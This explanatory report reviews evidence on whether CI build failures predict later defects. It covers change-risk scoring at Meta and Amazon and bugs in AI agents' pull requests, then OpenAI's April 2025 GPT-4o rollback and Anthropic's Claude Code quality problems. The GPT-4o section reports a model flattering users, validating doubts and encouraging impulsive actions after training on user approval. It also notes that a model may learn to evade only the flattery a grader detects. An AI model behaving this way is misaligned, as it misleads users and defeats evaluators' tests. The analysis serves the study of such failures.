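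The first replication is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it included some data from operation and still found a positive link. Its weakness as a replication is that it studied a different kind of software, consumer products written mostly in the programming language C. These were developed at a single site, while more than 20 design centres worked on the original switching system. The result may depend on the product or on how the company organised the work.

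Even the distinction between early and later faults is unclear when releases follow each other closely. In *Paper*, a blog post about the original study, Pipitone (2009) asks when a later fault of one release becomes an early fault of the next. Fenton and Ohlsson assigned each fault to a release by how close the fault was to certain milestones, but Pipitone didn't find their rule entirely clear.

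The samples also differ. Galinac Grbac and colleagues included only modules with at least one reported fault. Leaving out modules with no faults at any stage should make a positive link harder to find, which makes their result more convincing. But they also removed two modules from the fourth release because these had unusually many faults compared with other test stages and other modules. Modules with many faults at one stage and few at another weaken a positive link, and the release had only 71 modules, so removing two could have affected the result.

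### Many faults may mean thorough testing

Fenton and Neil have a simple explanation for the original result. Testers may have examined some modules thoroughly, found many faults and had them repaired, leaving few for users to find. They may have hardly tested other modules, so those looked clean until people started to use them. The number of faults found also depends on how much a module is used, since nobody will find a fault in code that never runs.

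In another paper, *Software Metrics* (2000), Fenton and Neil compare this to predicting how much someone will eat at dinner from how much they ate at lunch. A person who ate a huge lunch may be a big eater who will also eat a lot at dinner, or may be too full to want any.

The explanation is plausible, but the original study couldn't test it because it had no data on testing effort. In their 1999 *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil write only that the modules with many early faults "may genuinely be very well tested". In the 2000 paper, they state as fact that most of those modules "just happened to be very well tested", but they cite no new measurements of testing effort for them.

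*Software Metrics and Risk* models the process with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities with a table of probabilities for each, so that entering one known value updates the estimates of all the others. Given a module with fewer than 10 defects before release and 30 to 40 afterwards, the network estimates that the module probably had very little testing and very heavy use. Given a complex module with a lot of testing and 30 to 40 defects found, it predicts an average of about 5 defects in operation. But the probabilities come partly from expert judgement, and the experts presumably already believed that testing removes defects. The network therefore shows that the explanation is coherent, but does not show that it is what happened at Ericsson.

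A little algebra shows how both results could be right. If a module contains F faults and testing finds a share e of them, it finds e × F faults and leaves (1 − e) × F for later.

If modules differ mainly in how many faults they contain, those with more early faults also tend to have more later ones. For example, if early testing finds 80% of the faults in every module (e = 80%), a module with 50 faults has 40 early and 10 later, and one with 200 faults has 160 early and 40 later. If modules differ mainly in how well people test them, those with more early faults tend to have fewer later ones. For example, if two modules have 100 faults each and early testing finds 90% of them in one and 30% in the other, the first has 90 early and 10 later, and the second has 30 early and 70 later.

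If this explanation is right, testing effort was uneven in the original project and more even in the later ones. That could be true, but neither replication measured effort. Andersson and Runeson had no data on it, and Galinac Grbac and colleagues left the question for future work.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from a different set of projects, which Wu, Wang and Yang studied in 2008. Galinac Grbac and colleagues report that in one project, the 38.4% of modules that were not fault-prone in testing had 94.4% of the faults found in the field. Those modules averaged about 27 times as many field faults per module as the rest. The next project did not repeat the pattern, although the same experienced developers worked on it with the same languages and tools. Wu and colleagues investigated the difference and attributed it to how much review and testing each project had received.

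This comparison covers very few projects, and an explanation found after a surprising result deserves some suspicion. But the link did change from one project to the next while the people and tools stayed the same, and a difference in testing effort is an obvious possible explanation.

Later work by the second replication's team also had mixed results. *Quantitative analysis of unit verification as predictor in large scale software engineering* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2016) examined whether the same patterns appear in unit verification, the code inspections and unit tests that come before function testing. It found patterns similar to those in later test stages across four releases, and suggested using the results for prediction. *Unit verification effects on reused components in sequential project releases* (Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2017) examined 520 units that developers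 had reused and modified over four projects. Unit verification results correlated with lower fault densities and smaller modifications, which fits the idea that early checking removes faults.

### How repairs can reverse the link

Uneven testing isn't necessary for an inverse link. Repairs can produce one even when every change goes through the same tests.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 code changes, 200 have a defect that the tests can detect. The tests catch 160 of these, which developers repair, and miss the other 40, so 840 changes pass. Some changes also have a second kind of defect that the tests can't detect, such as a crash on a type of data that no test covers.

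Suppose first that 5% of all changes have an undetectable defect, whether or not they also have a detectable one. Then 8 of the 160 repaired changes are still defective. Of the 840 that passed, 80 are defective, because 40 have a detectable defect that the tests missed and 5% of the other 800, or 40, have an undetectable one.

Now suppose the 200 changes with a detectable defect are error-prone in general, so that 15% of them also have an undetectable defect, while the rate for the other 800 stays at 5%.

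| | Defective among the 160 repaired | Defective among the 840 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable defects equally common everywhere | 8 (5%) | 80 (9.5%) |
| Undetectable defects more common in error-prone changes | 24 (15%) | 80 (9.5%) |

In the first case, changes that failed at first end up with about half the defect rate of those that passed (odds ratio 0.5). In the second, they end up with a clearly higher rate (odds ratio 1.68). A study of the first case would therefore find that early failures predict fewer defects, while a study of the second would find that they predict more. Yet in both cases the tests catch 80% of the detectable defects. Without the tests, 240 changes would be defective in each case, compared with 88 in the first and 104 in the second when the tests are used.

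The sign of the association depends on whether the rate of undetectable defects among error-prone changes is above or below 9.5%, the defect rate among changes that passed. Yu and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.315 for hard failures on GitHub, and matching it would require a rate of about 12%. A modest tendency for mistakes to occur together would be enough to produce that rate.

Test quality can also change the sign of the link. If the tests in the second case catch only 80 of the 200 detectable defects, the repaired changes are still defective 15% of the time, but the changes that passed now include 120 missed defects. Their defect rate rises to 17.4%, and the link becomes inverse. If the tests catch all 200, the rate among passing changes falls to 5%, a third of the rate among repaired ones. When every change gets the same tests, better tests make an early failure a stronger warning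 of later defects, because fewer defective changes pass. When some modules get much better tests than others, more early failures can instead go with fewer later defects, as Fenton and Neil suspect happened at Ericsson.

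## What millions of build records get wrong, and what predicts defects better

Uneven testing and repairs can both explain a weak or reversed link between failed builds and later defects, even if the recorded results are accurate. But many build results are wrong or misleading, and random errors make a link look weaker than it is. Correcting for the known error rates would slightly strengthen the link that Yu and colleagues found on GitHub. The size of a change, the history of the files it touches and the code itself all predict later defects better than build results do.

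### Passing builds that contain failures

*Noise and Heterogeneity in Historical Build Data* (Gallaba, Macho and colleagues, 2018) examined 3.7 million build jobs from 1,276 GitHub projects that used Travis-CI. A job runs the build once in one environment, such as a particular version of the programming language Ruby. The median build had three jobs, and the largest had 252.

Travis-CI lets developers mark jobs that may fail without failing the build. Of 496,240 passing builds, 59,904 (12%) contained at least one marked job that had failed. A Ruby login library used this setting sensibly while its team was adding support for more versions of Ruby. One of its builds passed even though 33 of the 38 jobs failed, and the team later got those jobs to pass and removed the setting. But a spreadsheet library kept the setting for all five years of its history, and 23 projects had it on in every build.

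The paper also reports that 9% of builds have a misleading or incorrect outcome, but this is largely the same finding, since 59,904 is about 9% of all builds in the data. The figure rises to 14% if every broken build that developers didn't fix immediately counts as a false failure. That definition seems too broad. One project, for example, had 485 broken builds in a row over 423 days, and its tests really were failing. The developers ended the run by switching some of the tests off.

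At least 44% of broken builds contained passing jobs. A build can therefore be marked broken whether the change fails everywhere or only on one old version of Ruby. The few people who use that version will hit a real bug, but most users won't notice anything.

Many failures are also weak evidence about the newest change. Gallaba and colleagues compared the details of 10,816 breakages and found that 67% repeated an earlier breakage in the same project. In a separate analysis of broken jobs that used the build tool Maven, only about a quarter broke because of failed tests. Travis-CI itself had stopped about another quarter, for instance because they ran too long.

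### Failures that the change didn't cause

A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code. For example, a test that waits two seconds for a server to answer may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Sun, Friberg and Staron interviewed eight practitioners at four companies for *"Good" and "Bad" Failures in Industrial CI/CD* (2025), and two of the practitioners named flaky tests and other intermittent failures as major causes of failed jobs.

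A build can also fail consistently for a reason outside the change, such as a colleague's earlier mistake. In *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026) studied these unrelated failures in seven open-source projects of the Apache Software Foundation. In one case, a build of the data tool Hive failed after a developer updated a component. About 19 hours later, developers confirmed that the update hadn't caused the failures and said they would merge it.

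Huang and colleagues searched the discussions after 77,354 build failures for words such as "unrelated" and "not relevant", and found them in 10,316 cases (13%). They also read a random sample of 383 failures and found 45 (12%) that developers had explicitly called unrelated. Developers typically took about four hours to decide this. The true share is probably higher because developers often don't write down that a failure was unrelated, although they sometimes call a failure unrelated wrongly.

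Evidence from the software company Atlassian also suggests that a failed build partly reflects the state of the project. *Practitioners' Challenges and Perceptions of CI Build Failure Predictions at Atlassian* (Hong, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2024) analysed 350,037 pull requests from 1,630 projects. The strongest predictors of a failed build were the project's recent and overall build failure rates, which mattered more than the number of files the pull request changed or how long its review took.

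### How much of the weak link is noise

Random errors in build records weaken the correlation between failed builds and later bugs by mixing passing and failing changes. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 changes really fail their first build, and 20% of these have a later bug, compared with 10% of the 9,000 that really pass. If the CI service records the wrong result for a random 10% of changes, it records 100 real failures as passes and 900 real passes as failures.

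| | Recorded failures | Their bug rate | Recorded passes | Their bug rate | Odds ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1,000 | 20% | 9,000 | 10% | 2.25 | 0.096 |
| 10% random errors | 1,800 | 15% | 8,200 | 10.1% | 1.57 | 0.060 |

An error rate of 10% reduces the correlation by more than a third. The drop is this large because real failures are rare, so the errors make half of the recorded failures false.

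If a share e of the results are wrong at random, the covariance between failures and bugs (the numerator of the correlation formula) shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true value, which is 0.8 times here. The denominator also grows, because the recorded share of failures rises from 10% to 18%, so the correlation falls to about 0.62 of its true value.

The measured error rates would distort the GitHub study's results less. Suppose, as before, that 15% of passing pull requests and 18.8% of hard failures have a later bug. Suppose also that 13% of the hard failures were false alarms, as in the Apache projects, and 12% of the passes missed a real failure, as on Travis-CI. The bug rates would then be about 19.5% after a real failure and 14.4% after a real pass. The odds ratio would rise from 1.315 to about 1.44, and the AUC of the build result alone would rise from 0.52 to 0.53, compared with 0.87 for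 Yu and colleagues' model, which used no CI information.

Noise would have to be far worse to hide a strong link. A real failure would mean a 50% chance of a later bug only if about 89% of the recorded hard failures were false alarms. The trivial failures and missing tests that Yu and colleagues found better explain most of the link's weakness.

This correction is rough, because real errors aren't random. Developers choose which failures to ignore, and unrelated failures are probably more common in code that many people are changing at once. Such code may also have more bugs. If so, the false alarms would strengthen the link between failures and defects, as they may have done in the Windows tests.

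### Scoring the risk of a change

In the GitHub data, the number of lines a pull request added and the number of past bugs in its files were more useful for predicting bugs than its CI result. Frequently edited files also had more later bugs. Meta has built a working system on similar predictors. Its diff risk score estimates how likely a code change (a "diff") is to cause a severe incident, such as the loss of a product's core functions or a serious privacy problem.

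Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe the design. Experts at Meta trace each incident to its cause by hand, so the data should have far fewer errors than bug data from the SZZ algorithm. The basic model is a logistic regression with about a dozen predictors, which the team chose from nearly 100 candidates. They include:

- the amount of code changed, relative to the size of the file
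- the number of files changed and of people who have edited them
- past incidents in the same file or folder
- the complexity of the code
- the author's experience.

The list includes no CI results, but this is only weak evidence against them, because the team also wanted predictors that were easy to explain to developers. Another reason is that Meta runs automated tests on its code before release, so the final test results of released changes probably vary little.

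The team trained its models on 855,282 changes and tested them on 181,052 later ones, which included 305 severe incidents. The table shows the share of incidents that Meta would have caught by blocking the changes with the highest scores.

| Share of changes blocked | Incidents caught by regression | Incidents caught by tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
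| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model read each change's title, its code and the list of test commands the author had run. Meta had trained it on past code changes, then tuned it on examples of changes that did and didn't cause incidents. Without the tuning, it did worse than the regression. The tuned model also beat the regression in another part of the company, which had 160 incidents. When each blocked 10% of changes, the tuned model caught 39.4% of the incidents and the regression caught 26.3%.

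Blocking changes at random would catch 10% of incidents for every 10% blocked. Hard failures on GitHub predict bugs little better than random selection. With soft failures excluded, pull requests with hard failures made up about 13% of all pull requests and about 15% of the buggy ones. The comparison with Meta is rough because severe incidents there are much rarer than ordinary bugs.

Even in the tuned model, a high risk score is weak evidence that any single change will cause an incident. Blocking the riskiest 10% would have stopped about 18,100 changes to catch 129 incidents, or one incident for every 140 blocked changes. Blocking that many can still be worthwhile when the alternative is to block everything. Meta used to freeze large parts of its code during sensitive periods such as the holiday shopping season. Meta (2025) reports that the score let engineers release more than 10,000 changes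 during one such period in 2024 with "minimal production impact", though it gives no incident count.

In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) tested another use in a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. For some changes, Meta added an expert reviewer and showed a warning if the author tried to merge without approval. This increased the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%. However, the trial's main result concerns the risk score, and a lower score does not necessarily mean fewer incidents.

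Amazon's streaming service reports much higher accuracy. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model for Prime Video that uses the code change but no history. On held-out data from 2024, 92.6% of the model's warnings were correct, and it caught 78.8% of the risky changes. The 92.6% depends heavily on the share of risky changes in the test data. About 5% of Prime Video's changes cause incidents, so if half the test changes were risky, for example, only about 40% of the model's warnings would be correct in normal use. The team planned to run the model silently during live events next, which would show how often its warnings are correct in practice.

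### Changes written by AI agents

The usual warning signs may be less informative for code that AI agents write. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They looked for pull requests that repaired the merged change within 30 days. A language model checked each possible repair. A researcher then rechecked a sample and found that 90% of the repairs the model had confirmed were genuine.

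Over the same months, 3.7% of the agents' pull requests and 2.3% of people's needed such a repair. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). This seems to conflict with Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' finding that agents introduce bugs about as often as people, or slightly less. The two studies used different projects and different ways of finding bugs. Agents' bugs may also get fixed sooner. About 70% of the repairs to agents' work came from the same agent, and an agent still active in a project can return to its mistakes within days.

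Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared pull requests that later needed a repair with those that didn't, using four measures a maintainer can see when merging: review time, review comments, the number of commits and the amount of code rewritten after the first version. Across all projects, the two groups were nearly the same on all four. Within a project, though, pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a repair, after adjusting for the number of files. On the study's scale, going from one commit to three raises the odds by about 72%. So repeated rework before merging looks like a stronger warning than a hard failure did on GitHub, although the study didn't test CI results.

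The size of a change also matters when AI agents write the code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Some agents seemed to introduce more problems than others, but the differences largely disappeared after adjusting for the amount of code changed. Most of these problems were signs of poor design, so they may never lead to a bug that users notice.

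### Whether adopting CI improves quality

Build results can predict later defects poorly and still help keep faults out of the shared code. At one of the companies that Sun and colleagues studied, developers ran about 15 times as many checks before merging as after, and the earlier checks failed about 1.7 times as often, so roughly 25 checks failed before merging for each one that failed afterwards. Some of the early failures were surely false alarms, but a real fault at that stage usually delays one developer, whereas a fault in the shared code can hold up a whole team.

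Whether this means fewer bugs for users is harder to establish, because projects that adopt CI differ from those that don't. In a 2023 study, Soares and colleagues tried to account for these differences with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first affects the second. They took the arrows from 39 earlier studies. Such a diagram implies that certain factors should be unrelated once others are held fixed. The team checked whether these implications held in a year of data from 148 projects and redrew the diagram where they didn't.

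The final diagram shows a direct effect of CI and another through communication. It also shows that project age can distort simple comparisons, because age is related to both CI and bug reports. This analysis is better evidence than a plain correlation, but the team used the same data both to correct the diagram and to support it. They also left out popularity because earlier studies linked it to bug reports but not to CI. Popular projects could easily be more likely to adopt CI, so part of CI's apparent effect may come from popularity.

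*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses build results and risk scores to approve some changes without a human reviewer. To qualify, a change written by a person must have acceptable CI results and, by default, a risk score among the lowest 5%. A language model then reads the code. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, including many by AI agents. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes. Most of that gap is probably because the system was given easy changes, such as removing unused code, so we can't tell from it how much the CI requirement contributes.

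## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good test results and a rollback within days

Model updates are far rarer than pull requests, so most of the evidence about them comes from single incidents that a developer later explained. One of the fullest explanations concerns OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update did well on almost every check before release, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, behavior that none of the formal tests had measured.

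### From release to rollback

OpenAI released the update over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April. Complaints began almost at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

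Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. Such a change takes effect quickly but influences a model less than further training does. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back before paying users, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the flattery.

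Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, so OpenAI treated the fault as a safety matter, with possible effects on mental health, emotional dependence and risky behaviour. A sycophantic model is unlikely to raise the objection that a person about to make a reckless decision may need to hear.

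### What the checks showed

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus some high-stakes questions | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Favourable |
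| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | | Not part of the release process |

The safety result comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the other results come from OpenAI. OpenAI gave no scores, so we can't tell how good the "generally good" results were.

The two accounts differ on what the expert testers noticed. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, the testers had identified the fault before release and given a much more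 specific warning than OpenAI's account suggests.

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. The company was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work had not yet led to a required test for new versions. Missing tests were also the main reason that repaired pull requests on GitHub still had bugs.

Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and researchers had since published several. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which a model gives feedback on an argument, a poem or a maths solution. The request is then repeated with an extra sentence, such as "I really like the argument" or "I wrote the argument". If the feedback becomes more positive, the model is responding to the user's feelings and not to the work. *On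 Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) used this test on models trained on user feedback, with another model judging which response was more positive.

It is less clear whether a test like this would have stopped the April update. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but asked what the tests would have shown. A model could judge poems fairly and still encourage someone's delusions over a long conversation. Outsiders can't settle this by running the tests on the April version because, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the most recent frozen copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI has made available dates from November 2024.

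### How useful changes combined badly

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights affect how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

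Here is an example of how this can happen, using invented numbers. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer a score of 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Two new signals, A and B, each give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9, and each has a weight of 0.3.

| Signals used in training | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal and A | 0.95 | 0.87 |
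| Main signal and B | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Main signal, A and B | 1.10 | 1.14 |

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one when the developer adds either signal alone, but lower when the developer adds both. Testing each change separately therefore finds nothing wrong. Only a test that measures flattery in the combined model can catch the problem.

The actual case was more complicated because the update also involved memory and newer data, which are not reward signals. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people inside the company reached a simpler conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

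### Why the A/B test missed it

The A/B test relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. Training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then measured, among other things, whether users gave it more thumbs-ups. So the model was likely to do well in the test whether its answers had become more useful or just more flattering.

Sharma and colleagues found that people, and the models that developers train to predict people's preferences, sometimes choose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. User approval was therefore both a flawed training target and a flawed test.

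Passing two checks is strong evidence only if the checks tend to miss different things. If each check misses a fault 20% of the time and their misses are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they miss it for the same reason, both will miss it 20% of the time, as often as one check alone.

The good A/B result may even have been a slight warning sign. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate updates, of which 100 are too flattering. Users prefer 90 of those 100 to the old version, but only 540 of the other 900. Of the 630 updates that pass the test, 90 (14%) are too flattering, compared with 10% of all the candidates.

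OpenAI also used the A/B test to choose among several candidates, which makes the problem worse because selecting for approval and return visits favors the most flattering version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. OpenAI chose a version called HH, partly because its users were more likely to come back each day.

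Users in the A/B test liked the model on average, while the complaints after release came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Most people may have continued to enjoy the new version. If so, the test correctly measured what users liked, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat that as a measure of how well the model behaved.

### The decision to release

OpenAI released the update because its automated evaluations and A/B tests were favourable, although some expert testers had doubts. It later called this decision "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting these results over the experts.

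The testers' doubts were valuable because they didn't depend on what users liked. In the same invented example, suppose expert testers object to 60% of the flattering updates and 10% of the sound ones. Among the 630 updates that pass the A/B test, they would object to 54 flattering ones and 54 sound ones. An objection would raise the chance that an update was too flattering from 14% to 50%, which is surely enough to justify a delay.

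The real figures could be much less favourable to the testers, because OpenAI didn't report how often they had objected to earlier updates. If they object to most new versions, and most of those turn out fine, ignoring their objections is more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

The April update shows that a model can pass a broad set of checks and still have a serious fault that none of them measures, but one incident can't show how often that happens. To estimate that, we would need to know how the other updates behaved, including the uneventful ones, which developers rarely write about in detail. We also don't know how users would have reacted to versions that OpenAI's checks rejected.

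At least one earlier GPT-4o update was also reported to be too sycophantic. OpenAI had released five major updates since May 2024, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" them had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG, the March version that OpenAI restored in the rollback. OpenAI chose GG because going back to an earlier version would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

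Restoring GG therefore only partly fixed the problem. This suggests a weakness in comparing each update with the previous version, as A/B tests do. If the previous version already has a fault, the new one can match or improve on it and still behave badly.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an early test for volunteers, better offline evaluations and fuller release notes. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted there was an easy fix and thought a full solution would require bigger changes to how companies train models.

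OpenAI did later test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports an average sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The offline test was therefore a fairly good guide to the improvement in real use.

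There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, they compare GPT-5 with a model known for flattery, and the card doesn't report how common sycophantic answers still were. Second, OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If similar grading produced the test results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery the grader detects, and both tests would miss the other kinds. This would repeat the problem with thumbs-up ratings, although the sycophancy score is a better measure.

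Independent testing suggests that most of the improvement was real. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations with models including GPT-4o and GPT-5. Two research assistants graded the answers for sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions. Weighted by severity, GPT-4o showed about three times as much of this behaviour as GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT interface. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The sample was small, with 14 conversations for each model and interface, and the graders agreed only moderately.

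It is harder to tell whether sycophancy tests now decide what OpenAI releases. The GPT-5 card's section on sycophancy gives no score that would have blocked the launch. Soon afterward, some users complained that GPT-5 felt cold, and OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier". The company said internal tests had found "no rise in sycophancy", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. So OpenAI had tested a small update for sycophancy, the kind of change that had gone wrong in April. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI didn't explain how the new model's compliments differed from sycophancy.

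The commercial pressure also continued. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 after users objected to its removal, and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

That month OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance, meaning answers that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The company still failed to predict a later increase in such answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated that GPT-5.4 would give 10.6 such answers per 100,000, slightly fewer than the 12.6 for the model before it, but the rate in real use was 32.1. Sycophancy was not among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, although OpenAI was still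 making its models less flattering in October 2026.

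## Claude's quality problems in 2025 and 2026: faults outside the model that tests missed

The flattery in GPT-4o came from further training. Anthropic, by contrast, has twice had to explain weeks of complaints about Claude when the model's weights had not changed. In summer 2025 the causes were faults in the systems that serve the model. In spring 2026 they were a default setting, a caching bug and a line in a system prompt.

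These faults affected quality rather than safety. Claude wrote worse code, lost track of its work or put Thai characters into English answers. Neither of Anthropic's postmortems (published accounts of what went wrong) reports that the model became more willing to do harm.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Most of the 2026 complaints arose in Claude Code, a coding tool that sends requests to the model and carries out the edits and commands that come back. Programmers call this kind of surrounding software a harness. In its postmortem of 23 April 2026, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

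| Change | In effect (2026) | Result of checks before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | No problem found |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | No drop in weeks of testing |

Anthropic's tests did detect a slight drop in quality from lowering the effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. Medium effort did slightly worse in internal tests but was much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default and explained why in a message inside the tool. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and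 after 34 days the company restored the old default.

Anthropic misjudged what users would accept here. A small average loss can also be a large loss for some users. Suppose medium effort does as well as high effort on the easy 90% of tasks, but solves 40% of the hard 10% instead of 60%. The overall score drops by only two points, while someone who uses the tool for hard problems gets a third fewer of them solved.

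### The bug that needed an idle hour

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of a recent conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. They discard the copy after a period of inactivity and must reprocess the whole conversation when the user returns. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that in an extreme case reprocessing could use up a significant part of a user's allowance. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour.

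Because of the bug, the tool deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and saved only the latest block. Suppose Claude chooses a roundabout design because the obvious one would break an older part of the program. After the user's lunch break, the code is still there but Claude's reason for it is gone, so Claude may simplify the design and break the older part. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out early.

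The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole program much as a user would) and use by Anthropic's own staff. But the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

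More tests of the usual kind would probably not have helped, since automated tests rarely pause for an hour in the middle of a task. A test could have simulated the pause, but it would also have had to run for several turns afterward, because the faulty version behaved as Anthropic intended on the first turn after the break.

Anthropic later ran its AI code-review tool on the faulty changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 missed it. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and the postmortem gives no count of false alarms.

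### A 3% drop

Anthropic added the length limits because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. The company told the model to keep text between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. But Anthropic believes this wordiness makes the model better at hard problems.

Anthropic tested the limits for weeks, saw no drop, and released them alongside Opus 4.7. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits. So the company could have found this problem before release by running more of its available evaluations.

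A drop in only one evaluation could be due to chance. If 20 independent evaluations each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is 64%. Finding the same drop in two models makes chance less likely, though Anthropic doesn't give the number of evaluations or the margin of error.

Outsiders would have struggled to detect a change this small. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. For a change in the pass rate to be statistically significant, it has to reach about 13.8 percentage points with one day's tasks, 4.8 points with 350 tasks, or 2.3 points with 1,400. The length limits lasted four days, in which the tracker would run 200 tasks, and the threshold for that many would be about 7 points.

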